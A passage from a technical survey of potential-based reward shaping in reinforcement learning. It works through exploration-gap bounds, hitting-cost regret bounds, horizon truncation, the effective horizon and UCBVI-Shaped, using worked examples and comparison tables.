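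[J(π') − J(g)] / √c

over all alternative policies π'. The number c, called the exploration radius, is the smallest number, at least 1, that meets the following condition: at each step of the episode, no state-action pair is more than c times as likely under π' or g as under the policy the agent explores with.

For example, suppose an episode is one choice between two actions, and the agent prefers the one worth 0 to the one worth 1. With ε = 0.1, it tries the better action 5% of the time, so c is 20 and the gap is 1/√20, or about 0.22. If it needed three such actions in a row to earn the reward of 1, c would be 20³ = 8,000 and the gap would be about 0.011.

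Dann and colleagues prove that a small gap means slow learning in the worst case. Their algorithm refits its Q-function to all its data before every episode. With high probability, the number of episodes in which its greedy policy has a gap of at least α is no more than about

H²d/α²,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here H is the length of an episode, and d measures the complexity of the class of value functions. For a table, d is the number of state-action pairs.

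Rewards enter the tabular definition only through the difference in return, J(π') − J(g). Shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so this difference stays the same. Shaping also doesn't affect the radius, which depends on how often policies visit each state. The gap and the bound are therefore unchanged.

### A tree with one good leaf

Dann and colleagues illustrate this with a binary tree of H levels. The agent starts at the root, chooses a branch H − 1 times and ends at a leaf. One leaf earns 1 and the others earn 0. Suppose the greedy policy picks the wrong branch at every state on the path to the good leaf. Only a policy that follows the whole path does better, and the agent explores that path with probability (ε/2)^(H−1). So

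c = (2/ε)^(H−1) and α = (ε/2)^((H−1)/2).

The paper inverts this radius, printing (ε/2)^(H−1), which would be less than 1, instead of (2/ε)^(H−1). It makes the same error in its general bound for ε-greedy exploration with A actions, where the proof gives (A/ε)^H. The gaps are correct. For a tree with 21 levels and ε = 0.1, c is 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶.

Their shaping term is Φ(s) − Φ(s'), so their potential is the negative of the one used here. In the usual convention, with γ = 1, the potential is 1 at every state on the correct path after the root, and 0 everywhere else. The first correct step then earns 1, later correct steps earn 0, and leaving the path earns −1. At the good leaf, the drop in potential at the end of the episode cancels the task's reward of 1. An agent that chose actions only by their immediate rewards would now find the good leaf, but the exploration gap does not change.

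The time ε-greedy learning takes depends on the estimates for actions the agent has not tried. Suppose they all start at 0. Once the agent tries the correct branch at the root, its estimate for that branch is 1 + 0 = 1, so the agent keeps choosing that branch. The first time it leaves the path at a later state, its estimate for that mistake falls to −1, below the 0 of the correct branch. The agent has to make each mistake only once, and Dann and colleagues estimate that learning takes about H/ε episodes. This requires ε to be small, around 1/H, because an agent that explores too often rarely gets far down the path.

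Now suppose the estimates start at −1. When the agent leaves the path, it loses 1 and then learns that the rest of the episode is worth 0, so it estimates the mistake at −1. The correct branch earns 0 and leads to a state whose actions still have estimates of −1, so the agent estimates that branch at −1 too. At the root, both branches have estimates of 0 once the agent has tried them. Every choice on the path is therefore a tie, and the agent has to guess the whole path in a single episode.

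The table gives rough numbers for 21 levels, assuming that the agent breaks ties at random and ε = 0.1.

| Reward | Starting estimates | Growth with H | Episodes for 21 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaf only | 0 | Exponential | About 1 million |
| Good leaf only | 1 | Exponential | At least half a million |
| Shaped | 0 | Polynomial, if ε is small enough | A few dozen |
| Shaped | −1 | Exponential | About 1 million |

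For the last row, Dann and colleagues treat the first choice as already learned, which gives half as many episodes, 2^(H−2). (They print this upside down as well.)

### Optimism in the right places

Dann and colleagues conclude that shaping helps in the tree because of optimistic initial estimates rather than ε-greedy exploration. An initial estimate of 0 is pessimistic under the original reward, because the correct path has a value of 1. Under the shaped reward, the rest of the path has a value of 0, so an initial estimate of 0 no longer underestimates it.

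The potential helps because it makes the agent optimistic only about the states that lead to the goal. By the same algebra as Wiewiora's equivalence, the shaped agent that starts at 0 matches an unshaped agent whose initial values are 1 on the correct path after the root and 0 elsewhere. An unshaped agent that starts at 1 everywhere is instead optimistic about every branch, so it checks one leaf after another until it finds the good one.

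For this algorithm, shaping can affect learning only through the starting estimates. Once the agent has tried every action in every state, refitting the table to the same data with shaping gives estimates of exactly Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the greedy choices are the same as without shaping.

However, the exponential time from a start of −1 depends on the refitting. A one-step Q-learner updates its estimate for the mistake using the next state's estimate, not the episode's final outcome. The first time it leaves the path, it combines the loss of 1 with the next state's starting estimate of −1, so its estimate for the mistake falls below −1. The estimate for the correct branch stays at −1, since the first-update threshold is zero when γ = 1. This agent would at first prefer the correct branch and would probably reach the good leaf much sooner.

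Dann and colleagues' upper bound has to cover all these cases because their algorithm does not specify estimates for untried actions. They also prove a lower bound of order S/α² for certain tasks with S states, where the agent must take the same action many times in a row to reach an uncertain reward but can give up earlier for a small, certain one. To remove the influence of starting estimates, they give the agent one sample of every state-action pair in advance. If the sample of the uncertain reward is 0, the agent gives up immediately and needs a long run of exploratory actions to sample that reward again. Shaping could not help because the agent has already tried every action in every state once.

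Rewards that are not potential-based can change the gap. If the agent in the tree earns 1/H for each correct step and keeps those rewards if it leaves the path, the gap rises to √(ε/2)/H. For 21 levels, 1/α² falls from about 10²⁶ to 8,820. The optimal policy stays the same, but a policy that follows half of the path now earns more than one that leaves at the root. Dann and colleagues also describe a grid where small rewards form a trail. A trail that leads to the goal makes the gap much larger, but if the trail leads to a distant corner, an agent that follows it has a gap as small as it would without the trail.

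### Why the result is limited to tables

With function approximation, the definition of the gap compares errors instead of visits. The Bellman error of a value function f is

f(s, a) − E[r + max f(s', b)],

where the maximum is over actions b. The radius c must now be large enough for every function in the class: its average squared error under π' or g can be at most c times its average under the exploration policy. These errors contain the reward, so shaping can affect the radius.

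It has no effect if subtracting or adding Φ never takes a function out of the class. The error of f − Φ under the shaped reward is

f(s, a) − Φ(s) − E[r + Φ(s') − Φ(s) + max f(s', b) − Φ(s')],

which reduces to the error of f under the original reward. The two tasks then involve the same set of errors. A table meets this condition, apart from limits on the range of its values, but a network of fixed size may not, so its radius could go up or down.

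Two other parts of the bound can also change. The complexity d depends on the set of possible Bellman errors, and the function class determines which greedy policies the agent can express and which alternatives count in the gap. Dann and colleagues prove invariance only in the tabular case and do not estimate how much any of these terms could change.

### The cost of reaching another state

UCRL2 explores more deliberately than an ε-greedy agent. It records the outcomes of each action and works out which rewards and transition probabilities are still plausible. It then follows the best policy for the most favourable plausible environment. This leads it to try actions it has seldom taken, because they could still turn out well.

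UCRL2 is usually analysed on tasks that never end, where the aim is to maximize the average reward per step. Its original regret bound after T steps is of order DS√(AT), for S states and A actions. The diameter D is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. The diameter does not depend on rewards, so shaping cannot change this bound.

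Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, replace the number of steps with a cost. A step that earns reward r costs r_max − r, where r_max is the largest possible reward. For each pair of states, they take the lowest expected total cost, over all policies, of reaching the second state from the first. The maximum expected hitting cost, κ, is the largest of these costs. No step costs more than r_max, so κ is at most r_max × D, and it can be much smaller if the agent earns high rewards on the way.

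This cost limits how much the values of two states can differ in UCRL2's optimistic model. An agent in the worse state can always travel to the better one and continue from there, which loses it at most κ. Dai and Walter use this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is no more than

34 × max(1, κ) × S × √(AT log(T/δ)).

### At most a factor of two

Their example has two states and a maximum reward of 1. Each step earns 0.89 on average in state 1 and 0.90 in state 2, whichever action the agent takes. One action stays, and the other switches states with probability 0.05, so switching takes 20 steps on average. The best policy moves to state 2 and stays there. Compared with earning the maximum reward at every step, the agent loses an average of 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 going from state 1 to state 2 and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 going back, so κ, the larger of the two, is 2.2.

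Dai and Walter set Φ to 0 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 2, with γ = 1.

| | Original reward | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for staying in state 1 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Average reward for trying to leave state 1 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Average reward for staying in state 2 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Average reward for trying to leave state 2 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Cost from state 1 to state 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
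| Cost from state 2 to state 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Cost of the round trip | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Maximum expected hitting cost, κ | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The immediate reward is now higher for the better action in both states, but κ has fallen by less than 5%. No other potential can lower κ further, because the round-trip cost is still 4.2 and one direction must account for at least half of it.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose the journey from s to s' has the highest cost, κ, and the return journey costs k. Shaping lowers the cost of the first journey by Φ(s') − Φ(s) for every policy that completes it, and raises the cost of the return by the same amount, so the two still add up to κ + k. Costs are never negative, so this sum is at least κ, and at least one of the journeys must cost κ/2 or more after shaping. The new maximum is therefore at least half the old one. It is also at most double the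 old one, because shaping with −Φ restores the original task, and that step cannot reduce the maximum by more than half either.

Shaping nearly halves κ only if the return journey has almost no cost. If state 2 in the example gave a reward of nearly 1 per step, the two costs would be 2.2 and almost 0, and the best potential would make both about 1.1.

The theorem requires κ to be finite and the best average reward to be below r_max. Otherwise an agent might collect the maximum reward forever without reaching its destination, and the potentials would not cancel. Shaped rewards must also stay between 0 and r_max, which restricts the choice of potential. In the version with a nearly free return, the potential of state 2 would have to be about 1.1, so the reward for a successful switch would be about 1.99, above the task's maximum of 1. The designer would instead have to give the average shaping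 reward on every attempt. Dai and Walter acknowledge that a potential chosen without knowing the task may break this limit, which makes it hard to apply their results directly to shaping in practice.

### What the bounds say about learning speed

A regret bound is an upper limit, and actual regret can be far below it. In the two-state example, even the worst policy loses only 0.01 per step, or 10,000 over a million steps. With δ = 0.05, the bound for a million steps is about 870,000. The bound drops below the worst policy's loss only after about 11.7 billion steps without shaping, or 10.6 billion with it. A factor of two between two such bounds does not limit the ratio between the actual regrets. The bound for the tree is also loose, since 1/α² is about 10²⁶ whether the agent needs a few dozen episodes or a million.

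To test how well such bounds predict practice, Laidlaw and colleagues computed five sample-complexity bounds for 155 deterministic tasks and compared them with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed. One bound for algorithms that explore deliberately was typically within a factor of 20 of the actual number for PPO and 31 for DQN, but it ranked the tasks poorly, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.31. They left out Dann and colleagues' bound, which they describe as impractical and often vacuous.

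Three of the five bounds do not depend on rewards, so they predict that shaping has no effect. In Laidlaw and colleagues' shaped MiniGrid tasks, this prediction was typically wrong by a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, so the actual effect of shaping was typically that large, in either direction. These figures exclude tasks where shaping determined whether the algorithm learned at all.

The limit of two is also specific to κ, not general to average-reward learning. Newer bounds use the bias span, which measures how much total reward an agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in state 1 loses 0.01 per step for 20 steps, so the span is 0.2. Shaping subtracts each state's potential from its relative value, so Dai and Walter's potential halves the span to 0.1. A potential of 0.2 in state 2 would reduce the span to zero,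 but a successful switch would then give a reward of 1.09, above the assumed maximum.

When Dai and Walter wrote, an algorithm could benefit from a small span only if it knew an upper bound on the span in advance. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, removed this requirement with a practical algorithm whose regret is of order √(span × SAT). A small span still may not help much early in training. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that an algorithm without this knowledge must explore for longer in case the span is large, which increases its regret on tasks where the span is small. A designer with a good potential may therefore have to tell the algorithm how good it is. Some methods use approximate values directly to scale exploration bonuses and limit estimates, and Halconruy (2025),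 in *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, notes that this gives much tighter regret bounds.

Both theorems are consistent with the large effects of shaping in earlier experiments. Neither bound applies to PPO, which is not an ε-greedy value-based algorithm or a version of UCRL2. The corridor with two goals is closer to Dann and colleagues' setting. In the corridor, a policy that always goes left has the same exploration gap under both potentials, even though they usually lead a Q-learner initialized at zero to different goals. Dai and Walter expect that shaping might matter more in discounted tasks, or for Sarsa with ε-greedy exploration, and Dai (2022) repeats the point in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*.

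## Conditions under which shaping reduces the data needed

The bounds in the previous section allow shaping to reduce the data needed only a little. Other results suggest that large reductions are possible if the agent can plan over fewer steps or skip states that can't matter. To get these reductions, the designer has to change the algorithm so that it relies on the potential, not just add F to the reward.

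### Looking one step ahead

Suppose an agent cares only about its next shaped reward. In state s, it picks the action with the highest average of

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the agent compares actions by their average r + γΦ(s'). This is a one-step lookahead in which Φ(s') replaces the return from s' onward. If Φ = V*, the average equals Q*(s, a), so the agent acts optimally without looking further ahead.

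Now suppose Φ is only within e of V* in every state. The lookahead can overrate one action by at most γe and underrate the best one by at most γe, so the chosen action is worse than the best by at most 2γe. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted total is then

2γe + γ × 2γe + γ² × 2γe + … = 2γe/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the loss can reach 1.8, which is 18 times the error in the potential.

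A task with two states comes close to this limit. In state A, the agent can stay, for a reward of −0.17 per step, or leave for state B, for a reward of 0. Nothing further happens in B, so both states have an optimal value of 0. If Φ(A) = 0.1 and Φ(B) = −0.1, staying scores −0.17 + 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.08 and leaving scores 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09. The agent therefore stays forever, and its return is 0.17/(1 − 0.9) = 1.7 below the optimum. An agent that found the optimal policy for the same shaped rewards with γ = 0.9 would leave, because the shaping terms cancel over the whole path.

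Adding a constant to the potential doesn't affect the lookahead in a task that never ends, but it does matter if episodes can end, because terminal states keep a potential of zero. In the corridor with two goals, the right-goal potential is more than 1 below V* in every position. At position −1, a one-step lookahead compares 0.5 for entering the left goal with 0.95 × (−0.6) = −0.57 for turning back, so the agent takes the worse goal. From position 0, the agent correctly goes right with a one-step lookahead but goes left with a two-step lookahead, which reaches the left goal. Adding 1.2 to the potential of every non-terminal position fixes both problems. Turning back from −1 then scores 0.57, and a one-step lookahead is optimal in every position.

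All of this assumes an agent that knows what its actions do. A learner has to find out by trial and error which action earns which shaped reward. Suppose a deterministic task takes 20 decisions with four actions each, and only one of the 4²⁰ (about a trillion) possible sequences reaches the goal. If Φ = V*, every wrong action immediately earns a negative shaped reward, so an agent that rules out any action that earns one makes at most 3 × 20 = 60 mistakes.

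Random variation in the shaped rewards makes it take longer to find the better action. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and two actions differ by 0.1 on average, the agent has to try each about 800 times before the difference reaches two standard errors. The agent must also actually try the actions, and unsuitable initial Q-values can prevent that even with a perfect potential.

### Planning over a shorter horizon

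An agent with an imperfect potential can look further ahead before relying on it. Suppose it plans k steps at a time to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏΦ(sₖ).

This is the same as maximising the discounted sum of the next k shaped rewards, because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the agent follows each plan to its end before making another, the one-step argument holds with γᵏ in place of γ, and the loss is at most 2γᵏe/(1 − γᵏ). The table again uses γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1.

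| Steps planned | Largest possible loss | Sequences of four actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 0.11 | About 1 million |
| 20 | 0.03 | About 1 trillion |

A better potential therefore lets the agent plan over fewer steps for the same loss. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) introduced the term "reward horizon" for how far ahead an agent has to look before its rewards become a good guide. They proved that when the reward horizon is short, learning time can depend on the size of a critical region instead of the whole task. This region is a set of states where behaving well is enough to behave well overall.

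*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) applies the idea to learning from an expert. The method uses an estimate of the expert's value function as the potential, then searches for a policy that maximises the shaped reward over a limited number of steps. One step is enough if the estimate of V* is perfect, but the search has to cover more steps as the estimate gets worse, until it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

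Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, shorten the horizon gradually instead of cutting it off. They lower the discount factor from γ to λγ, with λ between 0 and 1, and make up for the lost future by adding (1 − λ)γΦ(s') to each reward. The connection to shaping comes from splitting the ordinary shaped reward in two:

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [r + (1 − λ)γΦ(s')] + [λγΦ(s') − Φ(s)].

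The second bracket is potential-based shaping for an agent whose discount factor is λγ, so it doesn't change how that agent should rank policies. The method therefore amounts to shaping the reward with the original γ and then learning with a smaller one. At each step, a fraction 1 − λ of the estimated future return comes from the potential and the rest from learning. The largest possible loss shrinks by the same factor, to (1 − λ) × 2γe/(1 − γ).

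| λ | Discount factor used in learning | Rough horizon, 1/(1 − λγ) | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 step | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 steps | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 steps | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 steps | 0 |

For this task, setting λ = 0.9 nearly halves the horizon, and the possible loss is 90% smaller than if the agent relied completely on the potential. A shorter horizon usually makes returns less noisy, and many bounds on learning time grow with a power of the horizon.

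The drawback of setting λ below 1 is bias, because the shaped task can then have a different optimal policy from the original, and more data will not correct this. In the two-state task, an agent with λ = 0 stays in A forever, while one with λ = 0.5 correctly leaves. Generalised advantage estimation also sums shaped rewards under the discount γλ, but its potential is the critic, which keeps improving during training, whereas the error in a designer's fixed potential remains.

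### The effective horizon

Standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms don't plan with a potential, so their need for data may depend on other features of a task. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for such a feature by studying a very simple algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It works out a sequence of actions for a task without randomness, one decision at a time:

1. From the current state, it tries every possible sequence of k actions.
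2. After each sequence, it acts at random until the episode ends. It repeats this m times and averages the returns.
3. It fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next decision.

For an episode of T steps with A actions, this takes T²Aᵏm steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as T²Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A m

is the effective horizon. It combines how far the algorithm has to search with how many random episodes it needs to compare the results.

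Suppose an episode has 20 steps, with two possible actions at each. If only one complete action sequence earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode, and any algorithm may need about 10 million steps in the worst case. If every correct action earns 1 and other actions earn nothing, a correct first action followed by random play scores higher on average than a wrong one followed by random play. The effective horizon then grows only with the logarithm of the episode length, and GORP needs on the order of 16,000 steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

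To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues computed complete tables of states, actions and rewards for 155 tasks: 67 from Atari, 55 from Procgen (a collection of generated video games) and 33 from MiniGrid. Some had tens of millions of states. In 104 tasks, the agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value under random play. PPO solved 80 of these within 5 million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. In one version of the paper, the correlation between the bound based on the effective horizon and the number of steps needed was 0.79 for PPO and 0.65 for DQN.

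Potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero does not change GORP's choices or the effective horizon, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe shaping as a way to turn a sparse reward into a dense one. GORP only compares returns that start from the same state s, and shaping subtracts Φ(s) from all of them, so their ranking stays the same for any potential.

To get the dense reward in the example, the designer would set Φ to the number of correct actions so far and keep that value when the episode ends. If the final potential is zero, the last step cancels all the earlier shaping reward, and an episode of random play gives the agent no more information than it would without shaping.

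### Measured and predicted effects on PPO and DQN

Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the 33 MiniGrid tasks. They used three potentials, where they applied:

- minus the number of moves to the nearest goal, ignoring obstacles
- the number of open doors
- the number of objects the agent had picked up at least once

They also combined the last two. They added Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward, and their formula treats the final step of an episode like any other. If they applied it as written, the potential of the final state stays in the return. A failed episode then scores better if it ends closer to the goal, as in the maze experiment by Trott and colleagues. An open door adds 1 to the return, as much as completing the task does, even if it leads nowhere useful.

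Laidlaw and colleagues also used mismatched discount factors. They trained PPO and DQN with γ = 0.99, because both performed much worse on these tasks with γ = 1, but left the shaping term undiscounted. As in the humanoid experiments, this adds 0.01 × Φ(s') to the reward at every step, which here lowers the reward by 0.01 for each move that separates the agent from the goal. These experiments therefore tested a method close to potential-based shaping, but without its full guarantee.

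For each task, they measured how much shaping changed the number of steps needed to find an optimal policy, and compared this with the change each theory predicted. The results in the table come from the same version of the paper as the correlations above. The typical error is the median factor by which a prediction missed the measured change, so an error of 2 means the prediction was either double or half the measured change.

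| Basis of the prediction | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective planning window | 0.10 | 0.49 | 196 | 89 |
| Effective horizon | 0.41 | 0.30 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Bounds that ignore rewards | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Effect on the other algorithm | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective planning window is how many steps ahead an agent has to look if it ignores all later rewards. It is the closest of these measures to a lookahead with Φ, since it is a single step in any task when Φ = V*. It greatly overestimated the effect of shaping, so PPO and DQN evidently don't get most of the benefit a planner could get from the same potentials, at least on tasks they can also solve without shaping.

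The effective horizon was better at predicting where shaping would help more or less. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that it accurately captures the effects of shaping. The correlations give this some support, but its typical errors were larger than those of the bounds that don't depend on rewards, which predict no change. Since true potential-based shaping would leave the effective horizon unchanged, any change it predicted probably came from the potential that agents kept at the end of an episode.

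Because those bounds predict no change from shaping, their errors also measure its effect. Shaping typically changed the number of steps by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 1.5 for DQN. The previous section's figures, from another version of the paper, were 1.3 and 1.9. The two versions differ on which algorithm shaping affected more, but in both the typical effect is less than a factor of three.

This measure treats a speed-up and a slowdown of the same size alike, so it does not show how often shaping slowed learning. Still, the last row of the table shows that the effect of shaping on PPO is a poor predictor of its effect on DQN in the same task, so a designer who switches algorithms should test the potential again.

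The tasks are also easier in one respect than Khabibullaev and Dandekar's navigation tasks, because each has a single fixed map and starting state, so the agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. If a potential helps an agent cope with new maps, that benefit would not appear here.

### Tasks with random outcomes

GORP can't handle stochastic environments because it has to return to exactly the same state many times. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with the SQIRL algorithm. SQIRL also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the returns from the states it happens to reach. It then improves these predictions with k − 1 rounds of bootstrapping, in place of GORP's search.

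The effective horizon for such tasks is

k + log_A(1/Δ²),

where Δ is the smallest gap between the predicted value of the best action and that of the next best, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With four actions, halving the gap adds 1 to the effective horizon, so the agent needs about four times as much data.

In versions of the 155 tasks where the environment ignored the agent's chosen action 25% of the time and repeated its previous one, PPO solved 96 tasks, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. This suggests that the theory captures much of what makes a task easy for standard algorithms. However, none of the main experiments used shaping.

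According to the formulas, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s), under random play and after each round of bootstrapping. The search depth k and the gap Δ therefore stay the same, unless the shaped returns need rescaling to fit between 0 and 1. If SQIRL stored its values in a table and had enough data on every action, it would choose the same actions with or without shaping.

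However, the bound on SQIRL's data also includes a factor for how hard the values are to learn by regression. With shaping, the network fits Q − Φ instead of Q, which can raise or lower this factor. In this theory, potential-based shaping helps only if the potential makes the values easier to fit. The starting estimates don't matter, because SQIRL explores at random rather than using them to choose actions.

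### Ruling out states

An estimate of V* can also reduce the data needed by showing the agent which parts of the environment it doesn't need to explore. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, use this idea in an algorithm called UCBVI-Shaped. (A different Gupta led the study of shaping as a policy-gradient baseline.) The original algorithm, UCBVI, learns a model of the environment and plans with it. It gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience with that action, which encourages the agent to try actions it has rarely taken.

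The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) and a number β of at least 1 such that, in every state,

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s).

βṼ(s) is an upper bound on the value of state s. UCBVI scales its bonuses by the episode length, H, because an unknown state could be worth up to H if each step can earn 1. The new version scales them by βṼ instead, so they become negligible sooner. It also clips its value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

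Clipping lets the agent leave whole regions unexplored. Suppose rewards come only at the end, the best route from a junction is worth 0.8, and the left branch leads to states where Ṽ = 0.3. With β = 1.5, the ceiling on the left branch's value is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, which is below 0.8. Once the agent has visited the branch enough times to learn where it leads, it stops taking it and never has to explore the states beyond. With β = 3, the ceiling is 0.9, so the agent can't use Ṽ to rule out the branch.

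If Ṽ never exceeds V*, the upper bound on an action's value is at most β times its true value, provided the action's immediate reward isn't negative. The estimate can then be used to rule out any action worth less than 1/β of the best one. For β = 1.5, that is every action worth less than two thirds of the best.

The number of visits needed before the agent drops an action is of order

(βṼ_max/Δ)²,

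where Ṽ_max is the largest estimate and Δ is now the distance by which the action's ceiling falls short of the best value. In the example, Δ is 0.35. If Ṽ_max = 1, the formula gives about 18 visits, but the constant in the paper's bonus multiplies this by 256, and there is a logarithmic factor as well. The proof therefore guarantees a saving mainly for long training runs or very large regions.

Let S' be the number of states that remain after the agent has dropped the states it can reach only through such actions. Gupta and colleagues prove that the regret over T episodes is, with high probability, of order

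H × βṼ_max × √(S'AT),

plus terms that grow only logarithmically with T. The comparable bound for UCBVI is of order H²√(SAT), where S counts all states.

The two improvements can differ greatly in size. Suppose H = 100, no episode can earn more than 1 in total, Ṽ_max = 1 and β = 1.5. Replacing H² with H × βṼ_max reduces the main term from 10,000 to 150, a factor of about 67. Ruling out half the states reduces it by a further factor of only √2. The designer could get the larger gain from only a single upper limit on the total reward, while the smaller gain needs an estimate for each state.

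Gupta and colleagues compared the versions in three kinds of maze: an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor where the agent starts in the middle and one side is irrelevant. They made the estimates by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, with β set to 1.5 or 1.9. The full algorithm generally had the lowest regret. The version with only clipping usually came next, followed by the version with only scaled bonuses and plain UCBVI. In these mazes, ruling out states usually reduced regret more than shrinking the bonuses did, whereas in the example above, shrinking the bonuses reduces the bound more.

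The gain was much larger in the double corridor than in the single one, where there was little to rule out. Values of β of 1.2 and 1.5 gave similar results, while very large values slowed learning. Poor estimates did less harm in the open grid than in the corridors, since the grid has many routes to the goal. All of these estimates started from the correct answer, which a designer would not have.

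If β is too small, the ceiling on the best route's value may lie below the true value, and the agent can abandon that route permanently. Potential-based shaping with a bad potential doesn't rule out the best policy in this way, but it may delay learning it for a very long time. Gupta and colleagues also tested a version that tries several values of β during training and learns which works best. It did about as well as the version given β, except when β was large.

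UCBVI-Shaped plans with the original reward plus the bonus and adds no shaping reward. Its gains therefore show that the information in Ṽ is useful, but they are not evidence about potential-based shaping as a way to deliver that information. Adding a shaping reward to ordinary UCBVI would have almost no effect, because UCBVI plans inside its learned model. That model is itself a Markov decision process, so the potentials cancel there as they do in the real task. Only the algorithm's cap of H on its estimates could make a difference.

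Gupta and colleagues contrast their method with that of Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, which shortens the horizon but doesn't reduce the number of states to explore. Shortening the horizon requires a potential that is close to V* up to a constant, at least in tasks that never end. Ruling out states instead requires an upper bound on V* that holds in every state and is low enough in bad regions to exclude them.

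The table sets the results side by side, with "estimate" standing for either Φ or Ṽ.

| Result | Setting | Condition on the estimate | Algorithm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookahead | Known environment | Within e of V* | Greedy on the next shaped reward | Plans one step, with a loss of at most 2γe/(1 − γ) |
| Laud and DeJong | Unknown environment | Gives a short reward horizon | Learner that looks ahead as far as the reward horizon | Learning time depends on the critical region, not the whole task |
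| Sun, Bagnell and Boots | Learning with an expert's values | Close to V* | Policy search over k steps | Shorter horizon, with some bias |
| Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan | Discounted tasks | Close to V* | Ordinary learner with discount λγ | Shorter horizon, with some bias |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, effective horizon | No randomness | Any potential, with zero at the end | GORP | None |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, random outcomes | Random outcomes, function approximation | Makes Q − Φ easier to fit than Q | SQIRL | Easier regression |
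| Gupta and colleagues | Episodes of fixed length, values in tables | V* ≤ βṼ in every state | UCBVI-Shaped, without a shaping reward | Smaller bonuses and fewer states to explore |
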